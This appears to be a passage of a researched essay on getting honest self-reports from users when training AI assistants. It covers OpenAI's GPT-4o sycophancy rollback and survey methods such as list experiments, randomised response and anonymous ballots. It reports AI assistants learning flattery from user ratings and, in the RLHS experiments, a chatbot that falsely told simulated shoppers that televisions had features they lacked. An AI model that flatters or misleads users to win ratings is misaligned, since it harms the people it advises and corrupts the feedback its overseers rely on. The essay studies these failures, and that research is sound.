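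Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a made-up example, the old training gives a plain reply a lead of 0.5 over a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. The plain reply still leads by 0.3 after any one change, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it.

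Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, with generally good results, and gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it that could delay a release. OpenAI gave the favourable user data more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

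The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. In the trial, OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people used the model. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than whether they enjoyed its replies.

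All of this could have happened even if every rating was honest. People who pressed thumbs-up after a flattering reply probably liked it, as participants in the controlled trials did, whether or not it helped them. Thumbs ratings also come only from people who choose to press a button, so they lack the random sampling that makes platform surveys harder to skew.

OpenAI describes the thumbs signal as one of several changes that may have contributed to the episode, and user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift toward sycophancy. The experiments by Williams and colleagues make that explanation plausible, because their models learned harmful flattery from simulated ratings. But OpenAI's two posts don't give the weight of the new signal, the results of the user trial, or the outcome of training with and without the thumbs data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came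 from the ratings, and the episode doesn't prove that training on user ratings makes models sycophantic.

### What AI companies say they will do instead

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure that. Asking users could still produce all the distortions of ordinary satisfaction surveys, and tracking who kept using ChatGPT would risk counting dependence as satisfaction.

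The second post's list of improvements doesn't mention long-term satisfaction again, but it is more specific about testing. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. These changes give user ratings less influence but don't remove them from training. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't focused enough on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

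Denton and colleagues at Google compare AI assistants with recommendation platforms, which moved from clicks to "long-term value" but usually measured it by whether people kept using the service. They want AI companies to track how people's thinking, relationships and feelings change over months of use instead. Their paper is a research argument and doesn't commit Google to training its models differently.

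Denton and colleagues also discuss Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model learns from written principles as well as people's preferences. This makes training depend less on what users like, so a principle against flattery could counteract ratings that reward it. But they point out that such methods still generally judge one output at a time. A single comforting reply may not break any principle, even if a year of such replies leaves someone less able to cope with disagreement.

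Studies that follow people for months are expensive, and their results usually arrive after the company has finished the model. An experiment at Facebook suggests a partial solution. The company ranked posts for a random group of users without most of its quality checks. After a month, this group was more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. An AI company could similarly keep a random group of users on an assistant trained without user ratings, and ask them and its other users about their lives as well as about the assistant. The comparison could show whether training on ratings had left people better off by their own account.

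## Tests of methods for getting more accurate answers

Asking users about their lives only helps if they answer accurately. Survey researchers have spent decades working on methods to encourage accurate answers, most of which hide the answer from somebody. Whether hiding it helps depends on why people misreport.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, list four conditions that must all hold before embarrassment or fear distorts an answer. The respondent has somebody in mind, thinks that person could find out the answer, thinks they would prefer a particular one, and expects something bad to happen if he gives a different one. A pilot who reports an 8 because he fears his airline's reaction would have no reason to do so if he were sure the airline couldn't trace his answer. But the person a respondent has in mind can also be himself. If a man types a 7 to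 convince himself that he's doing well, hiding his answer from everyone else won't remove the distortion.

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend hiding answers when respondents fear punishment or judgement, and using gentler wording or asking about other people when respondents are protecting their self-image. These methods don't help when respondents misread questions, misremember or use the scale differently from one another.

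### Lists and coins

Suppose researchers want to know how many employees of a company are unhappy with their lives. In a list experiment, they randomly split the staff into two groups. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and each person reports how many are true of them, but not which. The other group does the same with a list that also includes "I am unhappy with my life". If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.7, about 30% of the staff are unhappy, because the extra statement is the only difference between the lists. In the second group, only an answer of 0 or 4 reveals whether that person is unhappy.

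Randomised response uses chance instead. Suppose 200 people each flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully whether they are unhappy, and those who get tails say yes whatever the truth is. About 100 people will get tails, so if 130 say yes, about 30 of the 100 people with heads must be unhappy. In general,

share who are unhappy = 2 × share who say yes − 1

The rate is again 30%, so 60 of the 200 people are unhappy. All 60 say yes, but so do 70 others, which means someone who says yes has only a 46% chance of being unhappy.

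### Results when the truth is known

Researchers usually judge these methods by whether more people admit to something. By that standard, list experiments did better than direct questions in 63% of 48 comparisons. But confused respondents can also raise the rate of admission. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2021) could tell true admissions from mistaken ones because they had official records of who had voted in the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and London.

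The list experiments at first looked more accurate than the direct question, because in both places they found more non-voters and came closer to the true rate in the population. Kuhn and Vivyan then repeated the calculation separately for people who had voted and people who hadn't. Among actual voters, for example, the true rate of non-voting is zero, so any higher estimate is an error.

| Error | New Zealand, direct | New Zealand, list | London, direct | London, list |
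|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voters measured as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |
| Voters measured as non-voters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The surveys included few non-voters, so the figures for them are imprecise, but they show no sign that the lists made non-voters more honest. The lists also wrongly counted more voters as non-voters than the direct question did. Overall, the lists were less accurate than the direct question by 7 percentage points in New Zealand and 8 in London.

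Careless answers probably explain much of this. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so the calculation treats each of them as half an unhappy person. If 10% of the staff are unhappy and 10% answer at random, the estimate will be

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

even if nobody hides anything. In London, the list was least accurate among people who had answered quickly and couldn't recall the first or last statement.

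Bursztyn and colleagues know of only one other list experiment checked against individual records, the study of Ugandan businesses. About 18% of the tax evasion that experiment detected was false, compared with 5% for the direct question.

Randomised response has had more such tests, and its estimates were often far from the true rate. People may not trust the method. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, fewer than 23% of participants trusted it to make them completely anonymous, although more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions. Happy people may also refuse to say yes when they get tails, because doing so feels like a confession. If 20 people in the example refuse, the estimate falls from 30% to 10%, and if 40 refuse, it falls to −10%.

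None of these tests asked about happiness. Bursztyn and colleagues could draw on records of crime, economic outcomes, education, health, moral behaviour and voting, but there are no equivalent records of happiness. Lists might work better for unhappiness than for voting if people find unhappiness much more embarrassing, but the results so far give little reason to expect that.

### Bias and precision

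A list experiment is imprecise even when everyone follows the instructions, because only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

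A biased answer can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased one:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

In a survey of 2,000 people, a direct question that understates unhappiness by 3 points has a typical error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the list. The two methods are equally accurate when the direct question's bias is about 4 points, and the list is much more accurate when that bias is 10 points.

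Blair and colleagues also compared list experiments with direct questions across 30 years of research. The difference was typically under 10 points, and close to zero for some topics. They treat the difference as an estimate of the bias in direct questions, but Kuhn and Vivyan's results show that list experiments can be less accurate than direct questions.

Comparing two groups with a list experiment is harder still. With 2,000 people, the difference between the groups has to exceed about 20 percentage points to be detected reliably. A company that used a list experiment to compare two assistants would probably miss a 5-point rise in the share of unhappy users, which would mean 50,000 more unhappy people for every million users.

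### The ballot bag

Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tried a simpler way of hiding answers during a trial of job programmes in Egypt. They asked 8,385 people whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Everyone answered aloud to an interviewer, through a list experiment, and on an unsigned sheet of paper, which they folded and mixed with other people's in a transparent bag.

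Among men, 8.7% admitted such plans aloud, 13.2% on paper and 15.3% through the list. The paper estimate was about as precise as the spoken one, but the list estimate's standard error was 3.4 times as large as the paper estimate's.

The methods also gave different results on whether the job programmes had worked. The share of men who reported migration plans on paper fell by 5 percentage points. The share who reported them aloud fell by only 2.4 points, and the list experiment detected no effect. Hiding can explain the smaller fall in the spoken answers, because if about half of the men with such plans hide them from the interviewer, a real fall of 5 points will appear as a fall of about 2.5 points. Crépon and colleagues estimate that only 44% of the men who admitted plans on paper also admitted them aloud.

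Nobody knows the men's real plans, so the main evidence that the bag method is accurate is that its results roughly agree with the list method's. The project also lost bags containing about 9% of the answers, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. For measuring happiness, the bag method has the advantage that people can write a number from 0 to 10 on the paper, whereas the list and coin methods only work with yes-or-no questions.

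### Why group rates are hard to train on

A company could use a ballot bag to choose between two finished assistants. It would give each assistant's users a different colour of paper, as Crépon and colleagues did for people inside and outside the job programmes, and compare the two groups' averages.

Anonymous answer sheets are hard to use for training an assistant, because a reward model is trained on outputs paired with their ratings, and nobody can match a sheet to the conversation its author had. A company could print a code on each sheet, but then the answers would no longer be anonymous.

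Each randomised answer is linked to a person but contains little information. Engineers could still fit a reward model to a very large number of these answers, since they know how often the coin forces a yes. In the example with a true rate of 30%, they would need more than four times as many answers as with honest direct reports to get the same precision, which a large platform might manage. But if some people refuse to say yes after tails, the reward model will learn their refusals too. The company still couldn't tell whether a particular user who said yes needs help.

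### Anonymity, wording and other people

Letting people fill in a form alone is simpler and keeps each answer linked to the person who gave it. Some evidence from records also supports this method. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to telephone or web interviews about a 2019 local election. Removing the interviewer cut false claims of having voted by about a third, from 4.2% by telephone to 2.8% on the web.

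Promising anonymity is less reliable, because people have to believe the promise, and stressing it can alert them that the question is sensitive. Hiding answers from an interviewer may not be enough either. Crépon and colleagues cite research in Nigeria by Valente and others that found people gave fewer sensitive answers when analysts could still see individual responses. Someone who answers a survey while logged in to an app may hold back for the same reason, even without an interviewer.

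Forgiving wording is easy to add to a survey. A question about satisfaction might begin, "Many people go through times when life is disappointing." Näher and Krumpal tested this kind of wording on four topics, including antidepressant use, and found no consistent effect. The direct questions in New Zealand and London already mentioned that a lot of people hadn't managed to vote, yet more than a quarter of non-voters still claimed they had. With happiness, the wording might also change how people judge their lives, because reading about other people's disappointments may make them feel better about their own situation.

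Asking people about others spares them an embarrassing admission about themselves. Galesic and colleagues predicted elections more accurately by asking people how their friends would vote than by asking how they themselves would vote. But friends hide unhappiness from each other more than they hide their politics. Jordan and colleagues found that people underestimate how often their peers have negative experiences, so answers about friends' happiness would still carry some of the bias.

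Another method separates the question from the likely source of bias. Haaland and Roth recontact an experiment's participants for what looks like an unrelated study. Similarly, an AI company could have an independent survey firm ask users about their lives without mentioning the assistant. If the assistant has been telling users that those with a positive attitude benefit most, they will have less reason to show a positive attitude to a stranger who seems unaware of that claim. But they may have come to believe the claim. The company would also need their consent to a survey whose purpose it doesn't fully explain.

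### Corrections after the answers are in

Researchers can also correct for bias after a survey. Blair and colleagues point out that if researchers know the direction and rough size of a bias, they can adjust their estimate and keep the precision of a direct question. However, the size of the bias is hard to know.

Engineers could similarly adjust a reward model's scores to match better answers collected from a smaller group, perhaps on private forms. This would help if users add half a point to every rating out of politeness, an error that matters when training adds up the ratings of many exchanges. Calibration questions could also reduce the noise from strict and generous raters, as long as engineers average over many people.

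However, applying the same formula to all scores usually can't change which output ranks highest. In the earlier example, users reported more happiness under the harmful policy B than under policy A. Engineers can halve both scores or subtract a point from each, but B stays ahead under any formula that gives higher scores to higher reports. To put A ahead, they need more accurate answers from people who have suffered the harm that B causes. If the assistant later learns a new way to make people overstate their happiness, the old correction won't account for it.

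Engineers also call a model "calibrated" when its predictions match the data, but that kind of calibration leaves the reporting bias in place.

### Asking again later

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they design and judge for long-term wellbeing. Users who opted in could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The company would follow up days or weeks later to ask about things like regret and progress towards the user's goals. It would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only where it had validated them.

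Since such answers are rare and slow, Anderson and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to train on. A company could score individual replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. It could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. Or it could compare whole conversations by how much people later regret them, which would cost the most.

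Waiting before asking for ratings should reduce the influence of haste and the pleasure of being flattered. Someone who keeps asking an assistant whether an ambiguous text message means a man likes her may give top ratings to every reply of "he's probably just busy". Two months later, she may wish the assistant had been franker.

Waiting to survey users doesn't remove stigma and may add to it. A man who leaves his wife on an assistant's advice may find it harder to admit regret after six weeks, when all his friends know, than on the first evening. By then he may also misremember how he felt before, or use the scale differently. Users who had a bad experience may have stopped using the assistant before the follow-up arrives.

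The proposal also requires linking each answer to a conversation, which the ballot bag prevents. Respondents have more reason to worry about who will see their answers when those answers are more useful for training.

Validation is difficult for a similar reason. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but those are self-reports too and may share the follow-up's bias. Where a user has a concrete goal, such as going back to work, the company could instead check whether they did it.

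Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. They reply that companies currently optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good reason to collect follow-ups, though it is weaker support for training on them before anyone knows how biased they are.

### Feedback once the outcome is known

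When people rate advice on the spot, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, so an assistant can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to prevent this in chatbots that advise shoppers. Training on immediate ratings from simulated customers taught a chatbot to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell.

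Their alternative, hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. After the simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television lacks the feature they wanted. The judge, also a language model in these experiments, rates the chatbot only after seeing this.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. In the table, the value is −1 if the person buys something that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. Among options that do meet the requirement, cheaper ones have higher values, up to 1 for the cheapest.

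| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

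This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but shopping is an easy case. Anyone can check whether a television has a feature, and few people are ashamed to return one, but there is no similar way to check how someone will feel a year after a divorce.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes can be somewhat inaccurate without giving the assistant an incentive to mislead people, because what it tells the user doesn't affect the simulation. But systematic errors would still teach it to give bad advice. If the simulator learned about breakups from surveys in which people overstate how well they have recovered, it would predict quick recoveries, and the assistant would learn to recommend breakups too readily.

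Hindsight also doesn't help when the assistant has changed what someone wants. Alice, who ended up content with her unhealthy diet, would still give a good rating a year later.

### Telling a machine

If people edit their answers because another person will hear them, they might be more honest with a machine. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* describes research in which service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard assessment after deployment. But answers in the official assessment may also affect their careers, so the difference may not be due to talking to a machine.

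In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, many young people said they felt less anxious about using a chatbot than seeing a therapist. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a person. These answers are about comfort, and people who feel comfortable can still misreport.

Other findings are less favorable to chatbots. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* notes that in high-stakes settings such as healthcare, distrust of the technology may outweigh the relief of having no human listener. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), Rhim and colleagues found that people disclosed more to chatbots with a more conversational style, but also showed slightly more social desirability bias. This may be because people care more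 about impressing a chatbot that seems human.

People can also disclose more without answering more accurately. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants tended to overshare in chatbot interviews about a sensitive topic. When they could edit their transcripts with help from an AI, they revealed less identifying information without making the data less useful. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt less social pressure with a bot but saw less need to elaborate, so a company might get franker but less detailed answers.

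When an assistant asks about its own effects, users may answer less accurately because they want to be polite to it, are embarrassed about relying on it, or worry that the company stores the answer. The assistant can also influence the answer through how it leads up to the question. A plain form avoids this influence, so it seems safer until someone compares the two directly.

Companies could adapt the experiment proposed earlier for flattering AI to check the answers they train on. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new assistant, and randomly chooses who answers through their account and who answers anonymously:

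| Average life satisfaction | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers linked to an account | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Anonymous answers | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The linked answers suggest that the new assistant raised satisfaction by 0.4 points, while the anonymous answers show no improvement. If similar people responded in all four groups, the new assistant has probably changed what users are willing to tell the company. With 1,000 answers in each group, and if life satisfaction varies as much as it does in the British data, the company would detect a discrepancy this large about nine times out of ten, but it would still miss any change in what people tell themselves.
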